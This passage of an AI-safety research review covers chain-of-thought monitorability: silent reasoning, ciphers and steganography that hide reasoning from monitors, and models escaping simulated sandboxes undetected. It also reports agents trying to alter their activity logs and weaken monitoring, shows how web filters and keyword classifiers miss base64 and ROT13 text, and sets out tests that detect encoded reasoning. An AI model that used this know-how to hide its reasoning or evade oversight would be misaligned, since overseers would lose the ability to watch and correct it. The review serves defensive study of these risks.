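AISI also measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the models took.

Wang and colleagues link this ability to pretraining because base models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. The forum writer draganover (2026) collected more evidence of this correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. A plausible explanation is that web pages often state a result without the steps behind it, so a model can predict them better if it works out the result internally. A small example is decoding a line of ROT13 before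 the solution appears on the page. If so, better pretraining produces both fluency in codes and the ability to reason silently, but silent reasoning is useful for far more tasks.

Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes also help. draganover notes a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token. Looping weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument that a fixed number of layers forces models to write out long calculations. For example, a 50-layer model that runs its layers four times can do 200 layers' worth of sequential work before it has to write anything.

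More direct measurements also show the effect. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to report such changes, and Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist was one of those colleagues. Google DeepMind has also said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models.

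When a model's reasoning reveals less, a monitor has to rely more on the model's actions. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors do better when they can read the reasoning than when they see only actions, and that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. AISI tested a monitor that saw only actions while models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach. In the version with the weakest protections, 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for models tested earlier.

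For that result, AISI used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so only about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. A newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught almost every case in which escaping took the most complicated actions.

In some real incidents, the reasoning has stayed readable. OpenAI reported that Astra agents had tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but had been open about this in their chains of thought. METR found no evidence that any of the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning.

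Codes from the web look like a minor threat compared with reasoning that a model never writes down. A monitor can save a coded passage, flag it and try to decode it later. Unwritten reasoning leaves no such record, and it can occur without any motive to hide, because the model may not need to write. Silent reasoning also reduces the number of tasks for which a code would help, since a model would need one only for a plan too long to work out internally. The length of plan that models can work out internally seems to be rising quickly, but for very long plans, such as weeks of sabotage, a model would still have to keep notes somewhere.

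### Reasoning that is written but leaves something out

There is also a middle case, in which a model needs to write out its reasoning but doesn't mention everything that affected its answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, looked for this in four open models, using tasks such as difficult medical diagnoses. They checked how often a model gave the right diagnosis with and without a particular fact about the patient, and calculated

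R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the rate of right answers with the fact and p₀ the rate without it. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when the record states the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't (invented figures). Then R = (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.2, so the patient's sex must have influenced at least a fifth of the right answers. A monitorable chain of thought would mention it at least that often.

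To ensure that the models needed their chains of thought, Bürger and colleagues kept only cases in which a model would give the right answer less than 1% of the time without one. Even in these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers and another clinical fact influenced at least 24%, and the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. The models may have needed the text for other parts of the diagnosis, such as interpreting lab values, while the patient's sex affected the answer without a written step.

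Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to become visible in a model's reasoning once the model needs many consecutive steps to process that influence. They make an exception for models that are under direct pressure to hide their reasoning, have strong control over it, or reason illegibly. Reasoning in a fluent cipher would fall under the last exception, so codes matter most for the long, deliberate plans that monitors would otherwise have the best chance of catching.

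### Why the two measures are only proxies

Wang and colleagues conclude from unwritten reasoning and controllability that models will become harder to monitor as they scale, but they call both imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning roughly limits what it could keep out of its chain of thought. But a model that could answer immediately may still write out every step, in which case a monitor loses nothing.

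Controllability tests have a different weakness. They measure whether a model follows a user's request to reason in an unusual style, while an overseer wants to know whether a model with a bad aim would hide it without being asked. A model might try harder for its own goals than for a user's, or it might never try. OpenAI says the ideal test would use models that naturally pursue misaligned goals, which are hard to find.

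According to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), it is still an open question whether higher controllability lowers monitorability. The paper describes one study in which controllability predicted which models would obscure their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring. Following instructions about how to begin each sentence was among the useful predictors, but following instructions to change the case of letters was not. A cipher also changes text letter by letter, so this is a small reason to doubt that skill at ciphers would be a good warning sign.

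Models may also behave differently when there are signs that they are being watched. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. Such differences make it harder to tell from a test how readable a model's reasoning will be in ordinary use.

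### Training a model to keep its reasoning informative

These trends may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues added a stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought helps predict its own output. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, and the reward for an attempt is

r = (1 / length of output) × ln(P(output | its own reasoning) / average P(output | each attempt's reasoning))

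where every probability also takes the prompt into account. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task, and in one of them it cheats by hard-coding the answers to the tests. If its reasoning in that attempt describes the cheat, the cheating program might have a probability of 0.8 given that reasoning and almost zero given the other three. The average is then 0.2, and the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4, before dividing by the length. If the reasoning instead looks like that of the honest attempts, the program is equally likely given any of the four, and the reward is ln 1, which is zero.

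The training focuses mostly on the least informative attempts. It uses no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour, so the model doesn't learn how to get past any particular monitor. The researchers tried it on models whose reasoning they had first made less informative, including a coding model trained to cheat while evading a monitor and a customer-support model that had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects and hide its reasons.

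| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Attempts that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding | Cheating attempts that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer support | Replies that deny a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support | Denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying these rates gives the share of attempts in which the model misbehaves and the monitor misses it. That share fell from about 85% to 17% for the coding model and from about 34% to 2% for the customer-support model. Much of the improvement came from the models behaving better, which the training did not directly reward. Longer reasoning explains little of the gain in the coding test, because a model rewarded only for length wrote about as much, yet the monitor caught just 3.9% of its cheating.

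The third model had learned to shorten its reasoning, which saved money. On a set of hard science questions, the training restored 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the savings, but on competition maths it restored only 24%. After allowing for length, the researchers found no meaningful increase in controllability on the science questions, so the training doesn't seem to have taught the model to manipulate its reasoning. They have not yet shown that the gains persist after further training or in a model that actively tries to evade monitoring.

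This reward alone could encourage private codes, because a chain of thought in a code that only the model can decode still helps the model predict its output. The researchers therefore penalise changes in the model's outputs for a given prompt and chain of thought. If the word "marinade" previously had no effect on a model's answers, giving it a secret meaning would change the outputs that follow it, and the penalty would apply.

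That protection probably doesn't extend to codes from the web. A model fluent in ROT13 may already act on a ROT13 plan much as it would on the same plan in English. It could then switch to ROT13 without changing the meaning of any text, and the penalty would hardly apply. Nothing in the experiments suggests that a model did this, and the reward doesn't favor ROT13 over English. But a developer who used this training would still need a separate check that people can read the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues treat legibility as a problem that needs its own solution.

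## Would filtering coded text out of the training data help?

Filtering would probably make models less fluent in common codes, but a capable model could still learn a code from a program, a prompt or a little extra training. This is inferred from related evidence, because nobody seems to have published an experiment that removes coded text from training data and then measures how well the model handles ciphers. Ordinary web filters already remove most pages made up entirely of coded text. They keep English pages with a coded line or two, though some delete lines of base64 from them. These mixed pages probably teach a model more than the fully coded ones.

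### What ordinary web filters remove

Most public training sets start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that includes a lot of menus, error messages and gibberish. Developers clean it with simple rules. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) note in *The FineWeb Datasets* that companies often treat their data-cleaning choices as trade secrets, so the published rules are the best available guide.

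C4, the collection in which McCoy and colleagues counted mentions of shift ciphers, has some of the strictest filters. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) kept a page only if a language detector gave it at least a 99% probability of being English. From those pages, they kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. They also dropped every page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in code and rare in prose.

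DeepMind filtered web pages for Gopher, a language model from 2021, by checking their words. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a page needed 50 to 100,000 words with an average length of 3 to 10 characters, and at least 80% of the words had to contain a letter. It also needed at least two of eight common words: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". DeepMind applied these rules to its main web collection, which supplied 48% of the training data, but not to books, news or program code.

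In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) discarded pages whose language a classifier couldn't identify with a score above 0.5. They then trained a small model on Wikipedia, measured its perplexity on the remaining pages (how poorly it predicted them), and used that to sort the pages in each language into three equal groups. They kept the group with the highest perplexity because some of it was valid text with an unusual vocabulary, such as posts on specialist forums.

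FineWeb, a public set of 15 trillion tokens, combines several of these rules. Penedo and colleagues required a score of at least 0.65 for English and applied Gopher's rules with the original limits. They also used most of C4's rules, but not the one requiring lines to end in punctuation, which alone removed about 30% of all tokens. Instead, they dropped pages where no more than 12% of the lines ended in punctuation. *FineWeb2* (2025) extends the test for two common words to other languages, on the grounds that a page without any common words is often gibberish.

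All of these pipelines first extract the readable text from a page's code. That step should discard most of the base64 on the web before any rule applies, since embedded images are in the code.

### Three pages put through the rules

The table shows how the filters would treat three hypothetical pages. The first is entirely in base64, in lines of 76 characters like an old email attachment. The second is entirely in ROT13. The third is a 500-word English puzzle page with one coded line, the 36-character base64 version of "Meet me at the old bridge". The entries for language detection and perplexity are guesses, and the others follow from the filters' rules.

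| Rule | All base64 | All ROT13 | English with one base64 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4: 99% likely to be English | Removed | Probably removed | Kept |
| C4: three words and end punctuation in every line | Every line removed | Most lines kept | Only the coded line removed |
| Gopher: average word length of 3 to 10 | 76, removed | Same as English, kept | 4.76, kept |
| Gopher: two of eight common words | None, removed | Usually one at most, removed | Many, kept |
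| CCNet: perplexity | Worst third, but kept | Worst third, but kept | Little change, kept |

Base64 contains no spaces, so a program that splits text at spaces treats each line as a single word of 76 characters. Hexadecimal with a space after every byte fails at the low end of the range, because each "word" has two characters.

The ROT13 page has normal word lengths, but "the" has become "gur" and "and" has become "naq". One of the eight common words, "be", can still appear because it is ROT13 for "or". Hardly anything else in ordinary English turns into a word on the list, although a page about computer memory might get through because "GB" becomes "TO". A longer list that included both "or" and "be" would let ROT13 text through more easily, since ROT13 turns each into the other.

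The third page passes because the rule averages over the whole page. If the English words have 4.7 letters on average, the calculation is:

```
without the coded line   500 × 4.7 = 2,350     2,350 / 500 = 4.70
with the coded line      2,350 + 36 = 2,386    2,386 / 501 = 4.76
```

The string would push the average above 10 only if it were longer than 2,660 characters, which is enough base64 to encode about 350 words of English. The page could instead contain 101 separate lines of 36 characters and still pass.

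Small differences between versions of a rule can matter. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how such filters affect different kinds of web page, mentions that the developers of Dolma, another public data set, implemented Gopher's rule with the median word length instead of the mean. One long string can raise the mean but barely affects the median. Under Dolma's version, a page with 500 English words could contain hundreds of base64 lines and still pass.

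C4's line rules would remove the base64 line, which counts as one word and has no full stop, but would keep the same sentence in ROT13, which still has six words and its punctuation. FineWeb dropped the punctuation rule but kept the three-word minimum, so it would do the same.

These filters are therefore best at removing the coded text that a model learns least from, such as a page written entirely in ROT13, where nothing links the code to English. The puzzle page provides that link by printing the solution next to the coded line, but it passes every rule applied to whole pages.

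### Checking short stretches instead of whole pages

A filter aimed at coded text would have to check short stretches of a page, known as windows. Average word length still works as a test if the window is short enough. A ten-word window that includes the base64 line has an average of (9 × 4.7 + 36) / 10, or 7.8, and passes, while a five-word window has an average of (4 × 4.7 + 36) / 5, or 11.0, and fails. For this line, the rule works only in windows of five words or fewer.

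Spaces give a clearer signal. English has a space about every 5.7 characters, so a stretch of 36 characters usually has about six, while the base64 line has none. Over the whole page, though, the line lowers the share of spaces only from 17.5% to 17.3%.

A program can then decode the string and check whether the result is text. Only 95 of the 256 byte values are printable ASCII characters. If the 25 decoded bytes were random, all of them would be printable about twice in 100 billion tries. The test therefore separates coded English from encrypted data and images, which a developer might not need to remove.

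Letter frequencies can help detect ROT13, although spaces can't. In "Zrrg zr ng gur byq oevqtr", Z and Q each appear twice in 20 letters, although each makes up only about 0.1% of English text. A model based only on English letter frequencies needs 4.0 bits per letter for the original sentence and 5.8 for the ROT13 version. Over 20 letters, the difference is about 35 bits, so under this simple model the coded line is about 2^35, or over 30 billion, times as likely to be enciphered English as ordinary English. But those 20 letters raise the average for the whole page by only slightly more than 0.01 bits per letter.

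A filter will wrongly flag some real text, because web addresses, chemical names, protein sequences, passwords and foreign names also have unusual letters or no spaces. The puzzle page has about 80 windows of 36 characters. If a test wrongly flagged one window in 10,000 (an invented rate), it would flag at least one window on about 0.8% of pages that length. Deleting those pages would discard a lot of text from a corpus of trillions of tokens. Deleting only the flagged windows would remove 0.01% of the text.

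### Removing the line but keeping the page

Rathi and Radford (2026) compared these two approaches in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, after removing either whole medical documents or individual medical tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens did less harm than removing documents to the models' knowledge of biology, which the researchers wanted to keep.

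After token removal, the biggest models predicted medical text only as well as unfiltered models trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. After document removal, the figure was about 1/30.

Rathi and Radford use GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to explain why short passages matter. Its developers had trained it on English pages, but some of these contained brief French quotations, and the model learned basic French from them. Similarly, a coded line on a puzzle page takes up just over 1% of the page, so a filter that judges whole pages must either keep the line or discard the rest of the page with it.

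Experiments on filtering medical text compared two ways of removing tokens. Loss masking keeps the tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other method replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. The placeholder worked better for medicine. The choice probably matters even more for ciphers, because a model learns to decode by predicting the plain solution that follows a coded line. Masking the coded line would mostly remove the training to write the code, while the model would still see the line and could still lower its loss by decoding it.

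Labelling errors weaken filtering considerably. Rathi and Radford's best medical classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and when they added a few more errors at random, filtering became much less effective. Base64 is easier to label than medical text because decoding it provides a nearly exact test. Words spelled with digits are harder, since "br1dg3" looks much like a product name.

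### What filtering has done to other skills

Filtering can remove specialised scientific knowledge quite thoroughly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on topics related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge, and their general abilities showed no apparent decline.

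The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing subject during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it, over ten times as much training as earlier safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. But when a question came with a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models could use the passage. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

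Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material at a later stage of training and got a smaller effect. Its engineers noticed their models getting better at exploiting software flaws, which they had not set out to teach. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security content in its mid-training data, which a model sees between pretraining and fine-tuning, and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both for the public release of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding tasks.

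It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the source code and a short hint, and tested whether it could use each flaw to run code of its choice. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model on 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts therefore prevented only 9.5 points of a 57-point gain, about a sixth, although they doubled the share of tasks the model failed.

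One likely reason for the small effect is that the new model was built on K3, so whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining was still in the weights. Another is that exploiting a flaw draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

### Is reading a cipher more like biology or more like coding?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents. It seems to work less well on general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, which don't depend on particular facts. A memorised table for ROT13 resembles precise knowledge. Decoding by counting along the alphabet is more like a general tendency, because it needs only the alphabet and some arithmetic, which no filter can remove from a useful model.

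The rare shifts give a rough idea of what filtering would do. C4 mentions ROT13 about 60 times as often as ROT2, so a filter would have to remove about 98% of the ROT13 material to make the two equally rare. GPT-4 could read almost nothing in ROT2, which suggests that thorough filtering would have removed most of its ability to read ROT13. But o1 could read ordinary sentences in a rare shift about as well as in ROT13, using more tokens, so filtering might only make a reasoning model slower at reading the cipher.

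Filtering could still help oversight even if it only made models slower at using ciphers. GPT-4 had to write out the plain letters to work through a cipher, and a model that had to do this in its chain of thought would show a monitor the message it was trying to encode. However, newer models might do these steps internally, and nobody has tested whether filtering would prevent that.

It would also be hard to find and remove everything that teaches a cipher. A program that applies ROT13 needs little more than these two lines:

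```
abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz
nopqrstuvwxyzabcdefghijklm
```

Public software and tutorials contain code for encoding and decoding text, and Josefsson's base64 standard prints the full list of 64 characters. A filter that looks for coded sentences would miss most of this material, and Gopher's quality rules didn't apply to program code. Knowing the list doesn't make a model fluent in base64, but a strong model can use it as a starting point.

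Models can also learn a cipher from rules or examples in the prompt, much as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use a passage about biology in the prompt. Filtering the training data can't prevent this. Requests coded in invented ciphers rely on this kind of learning, and they worked better against GPT-4o than requests in common codes.

Retraining on coded text could also undo the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data on dangerous biology is scarce and expensive, and mention that a harmless substitute cost over $200,000 to build, including its tests. But anyone can produce unlimited ROT13 or base64 text with a few lines of code, so there would be enough even if a filtered model needed more than Fang and Marks used to teach a model to reason in ROT13.

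Even with these weaknesses, filtering might make a model less likely to start reasoning by itself in a code found on the web. No user would be there to explain the code, and the model would have learned it poorly, so it might not be useful enough for training to reward. This is the best argument for removing coded text, but no published report has documented a deployed model starting to reason in such a code by itself.

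A direct test would train two models on the same data, with coded lines removed for one of them, and compare them on ROT13, base64 and a new cipher. This would be expensive because it would need large models, since small ones can barely read ciphers. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solved none of Gross and colleagues' ROT13 prompts, so there might be no skill to remove in a study as large as O'Brien and colleagues'. Researchers could instead follow Rathi and Radford and measure how well small models predict coded text, although good prediction doesn't prove that a model can decode it.

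### What programmers and security staff would lose

Programmers regularly encounter base64 in email, web pages, configuration files and login tokens. A model with tools can decode a string with one command, so it doesn't need to convert it internally. But it still has to recognise the string as base64 and identify decoding as a step that might help, which a model trained on very little base64 might fail to do.

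Such filtering would affect security staff most. Malicious scripts often hide their commands in base64, and an analyst may want a model to notice them among thousands of lines of logs. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly argues that defenders need agents that can attack. It warns that filtering may slow misuse only for a while, because attackers can retrain open models or build their own.

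Filtering could also weaken the monitors. If a monitor and the model it watches were trained on the same filtered data, the monitor might not be able to read a code that a user had taught the model. Rathi and Radford made a proposal for a different purpose that might avoid this problem. They found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could add the removed material back later without starting again. They suggest giving a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users, and the full model could also serve as the monitor.

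It might at least be easy to train a filtered model to refuse text it can't read. After token removal, Rathi and Radford's model learned to refuse medical questions twice as reliably as the unfiltered one, while still answering ordinary questions. They attribute this to the model's ability to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether a request is dangerous. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. If the token-removal result carries over to codes, a developer could train a model to respond that it can't read a base64 request. But the model would also refuse harmless requests, such as a programmer asking what a string contains.

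### When the filter can't read the code

The opposite problem is that a filter for harmful content may miss the content when it is in code. In O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter, a program first looks for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and sends only documents with at least two of them to a classifier that considers the meaning. About 92% of pretraining documents never reach the classifier. In ROT13 "pathogen" is "cngubtra", so an English page with a coded passage about pathogens could skip the classifier and stay in the training data. C4's list of banned words would also miss the offensive jokes that Usenet posters put into ROT13.

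Quality rules would remove many such pages if the whole page were coded, and the ordinary web probably contains little dangerous material in coded form. The gap matters more when someone plants the data on purpose. Halawi and colleagues planted such data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and inspecting the training examples didn't reveal the attack.

Developers can reduce what a filter misses by decoding text before they screen it, as DecipherGuard does with users' requests. This takes little computation compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, and simple character tests need far less. Decoding would not reveal a message in an unknown substitution alphabet, but the program could set the passage aside as unreadable.

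Even a filter that could decode all coded text could miss some harmful data. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier identifies text about a subject, but that some text can build a skill without mentioning the subject. They suggest estimating how much each piece of training data contributes to a skill and filtering on that estimate.

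## Which tests would detect encoded reasoning?

A combination of tests would probably detect a model that reasoned in ROT13, base64 or another conspicuous code. Reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text is much harder to detect, and nobody seems to have published a reliable test for it. Ability tests measure whether a model can reason in a code, and dependence tests measure whether its answers depend on what it wrote. Text tests check for writing that seems out of place. Each can give a wrong result even when run correctly, and when encoded reasoning is rare, most positive results will be false.

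### Ability tests

To test a model's ability with codes, the tester first has it translate passages into and out of each code. The model then solves problems while reasoning only in that code, and the tester calculates the useful share, with filler as a control. It helps to order the codes from most to least common on the web, for example ROT13, then a rare shift such as ROT-12, then a random letter table that appears only in the prompt. If accuracy falls steeply along the list, the skill probably comes from web text. If the random table works nearly as well as ROT13, the model can learn codes from its prompt, so no list of known codes will cover every code it could use.

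The most thorough ability tests so far concern steganography. Schulz and colleagues turned off the chain of thought and had models do a hidden calculation inside the visible answer to an unrelated question. In one task, a ball starts under one of five cups, and the model has to track it through ten moves, recording its position after each move in some feature of the text, such as the formatting of successive words. They chose this task because, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, a transformer can track the ball internally for only a limited number of moves before it has to write the positions down.

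They compared this with two easier tasks. In one, the prompt supplied the numbers and the model only had to hide them. In the other, the model calculated in meaningless words, with no cover story. With prompting alone, some of the eight leading models could hide given numbers accurately without raising a monitor's suspicion, but essentially none could do so while also calculating the numbers. The models encoded the first few values correctly and the rest at chance level, which suggests that they worked out a few steps internally, wrote them down and never read them back. Only GPT-5.5 gained anything on the shell game from calculating in meaningless words.

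The tasks had the same order of difficulty in training. Every fine-tuned model learned the open code within 200 steps and learned to hide given numbers within 300 to 2,100 steps. Hidden calculation took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as hiding numbers, and several models did not learn it in the time allowed. Schulz and colleagues suspect that the model has too much to do at once, since for each token it must decode the last value, update it, encode the result and write a sensible answer.

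The exception was the knapsack problem, a puzzle in which the model tries several ways of packing weighted items into a bag. It can hide a number in which of the first items it includes, and because these choices are supposed to be arbitrary, doing so doesn't interfere with the puzzle. GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden yes-or-no value through 24 steps and got the final value right 92% of the time, compared with 46% without reasoning. In another run, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters was rewarded only for the right final value. It still began using the hiding scheme described in its prompt, and it got every final value right by step 30. This is the most worrying result in the study because that reward resembles ordinary training, although the model did not have to invent the scheme.

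A high score on an ability test doesn't show that a model ever uses the ability. A low score can also understate what a model can do. Claude models often refused to attempt steganography, so the researchers tested them only on the knapsack task, which didn't trigger refusals. They also tested most of the leading models only with prompts, the weakest of their methods. Small gains need checking too. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025) had reported a slight improvement from hidden reasoning, but Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment and concluded that the gain probably had another cause.

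### The transfer-learning proposal

On 4 December 2026, Shikhar Shiromani and three co-authors, working in the Meridian and MARS research programmes, published *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*. They propose to test for steganographic reasoning ability using transfer learning, the effect that training on one task has on how a model learns or performs another. They have released their code and experimental results.

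Transfer could be informative because a model that already had the necessary internal mechanisms should learn a new hiding scheme in far fewer training steps. In the fine-tuning results above, Qwen3.6-35B needed 10,200 steps to learn one form of steganographic reasoning but only 500 to hide given numbers. Measuring learning speed might also reveal an ability that a model doesn't show when prompted, because the test would not depend on the model's cooperation.

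Such a measurement could be misleading. A model might learn quickly because it is larger or good at formatting text, so a tester would need comparison models that clearly lack the ability to hide their reasoning. The measurement also requires fine-tuning. Even a clear result would show only that the model could hide its reasoning, as with any ability test.

### Dependence tests

Dependence tests change the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the standard set. They used a chatbot model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tests, and they tried four changes:

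- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence.
- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They had another model paraphrase the opening sentences.
- They replaced all of the reasoning with dots.

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on easy science questions. Giving the model dots instead of reasoning text did not make it more accurate than answering immediately, though dots do help some newer models. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly every test, so there was no sign that useful information was hidden in the wording.

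Paraphrasing can reveal a hidden code because it changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Suppose a model writes, "The walk takes 25 minutes. Six minus 25 minutes is 5:35." A paraphrase might read, "Since it's a 25-minute walk, you should set off at 5:35 to arrive by six." Anyone relying on the meaning could use either version. But if the model had stored a number in the choice between "takes" and "lasts", or in the first letter of each sentence, the paraphrase would have erased it, and answers that depended on that number would be less accurate. Lanham and colleagues did not show the paraphrasing model the question, so it couldn't solve the problem itself. They also left the last sentences unchanged, because those usually state the answer.

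For the same reason, paraphrasing misses several kinds of encoded reasoning. A capable paraphraser might translate a ROT13 line into English, and then the answer would stay the same and the reasoning would not appear encoded. In the knapsack puzzle, the model encodes the hidden number in its choice of items, which an accurate paraphrase has to keep. Schulz also counts alien reasoning as encoded reasoning, and a paraphrase would preserve an idea that nobody understands.

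Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) updated these tests for a recent open model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. They trained copies of it to reason badly in known ways. One copy replaced numbers and key terms according to a fixed codebook, one wrote reasoning about an unrelated problem, and one received the answer in advance and wrote reasoning to justify it. They then measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed when they removed, paraphrased or replaced the reasoning. The table shows the changes they expected.

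| Kind of reasoning | Remove it | Paraphrase it | Replace it with unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Answer suffers | Little change | Answer suffers |
| In a code | Answer suffers | Answer suffers | Answer suffers |
| Unrelated text, real work done internally | Answer suffers | Little change | Little change |
| Written to justify a known answer | Little change | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

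Only the coded row combines "answer suffers" in all three columns. For paraphrasing, the score is

score = (ln p₂ − ln p₁) / −(ln p₂ + ln p₁)

where p₁ is the probability of the answer after the original reasoning and p₂ the probability after the paraphrase. Zero means no change and values near −1 mean a large drop. If paraphrasing lowers the probability from 90% to 50%, the score is −0.74. But a drop from 99.9% to 99% gives −0.82, although it hardly matters in practice. A tester should therefore check accuracy as well, and compare scores with those of the same model before training, as Liu and colleagues did.

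On three sets of puzzles, each test mostly picked out the copy it was meant to detect. Paraphrasing worked best for the coded copy, but its signal weakened after the early part of training, most visibly on one of the puzzles. A developer who tested only the finished model might miss a code it had long used. Liu and colleagues recommend running the tests repeatedly during training. The experiment was fairly easy because the prompt contained the whole codebook.

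Other researchers have refined the individual changes. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of truncation by the drop in the answer's log-probability, which can detect a dependence on the reasoning too weak to change the answer. For example, a fall in probability from 90% to 30% is a drop of ln 3, or about 1.1, even if the most likely answer stays the same. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the reasoning with a single "..." instead of a long row of dots, citing evidence that repeated filler makes the measurement less reliable. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts single steps while reading the model's internal states, to distinguish a real breakdown in reasoning from a superficial change in the output. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) argues that such tests have the drawback of needing a new design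 for each task. It instead compares the influence of the prompt with that of the reasoning by using gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each token.

A tester who suspects a particular code can learn the most by altering one coded value. Schulz and colleagues did this to the models that had learned to calculate steganographically. After the first three or four values, no model recovered the correct sequence. Some carried the error forward, as expected if they were reading the coded values, while others produced values that fitted neither sequence. The researchers consider this good but not conclusive evidence that the models relied on the hidden text, because a model would not normally write anything like the edited text.

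Deleting plain English reasoning can also lower a model's accuracy, so a tester still has to find out whether other readers can use the text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), define a "steganographic gap" that depends on how differently readers behave after seeing a text, not on how the text looks. In a simple version, suppose a piece of reasoning raises the accuracy of the model that wrote it from 40% to 90%, but raises another equally capable model's accuracy only to 45% (invented figures). Most of the reasoning's value is then available only to the model that wrote it. In controlled experiments, Anwar and colleagues found that the gap varied with the strength of the encoding and the ability of the monitor. The comparison works less well when the writer is much more capable than any available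 reader, since a weaker reader may fail to follow a difficult argument even in plain English.

### Text tests

A text test needs only the written reasoning. A second model, the reference, flags passages to which it assigns low probability. A reference that can't decode base64 may need up to six bits to predict each character, so it would need roughly 200 bits for the 36-character base64 version of "Meet me at the old bridge", compared with about 25 for the English sentence. A difference that large is easy to detect in a short window of text.

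A better reference model can make this test worse. A model that handles base64 well could identify the encoding from the start of the string, then decode as it goes and use English patterns to predict the rest. In principle, this could reduce the string's total surprisal towards 25 bits, plus the surprisal of base64 appearing there at all. A small model, or simple counts of letters and spaces, might therefore detect web codes more sensitively than a leading model, though a leading model is still useful for reading whatever the detector finds.

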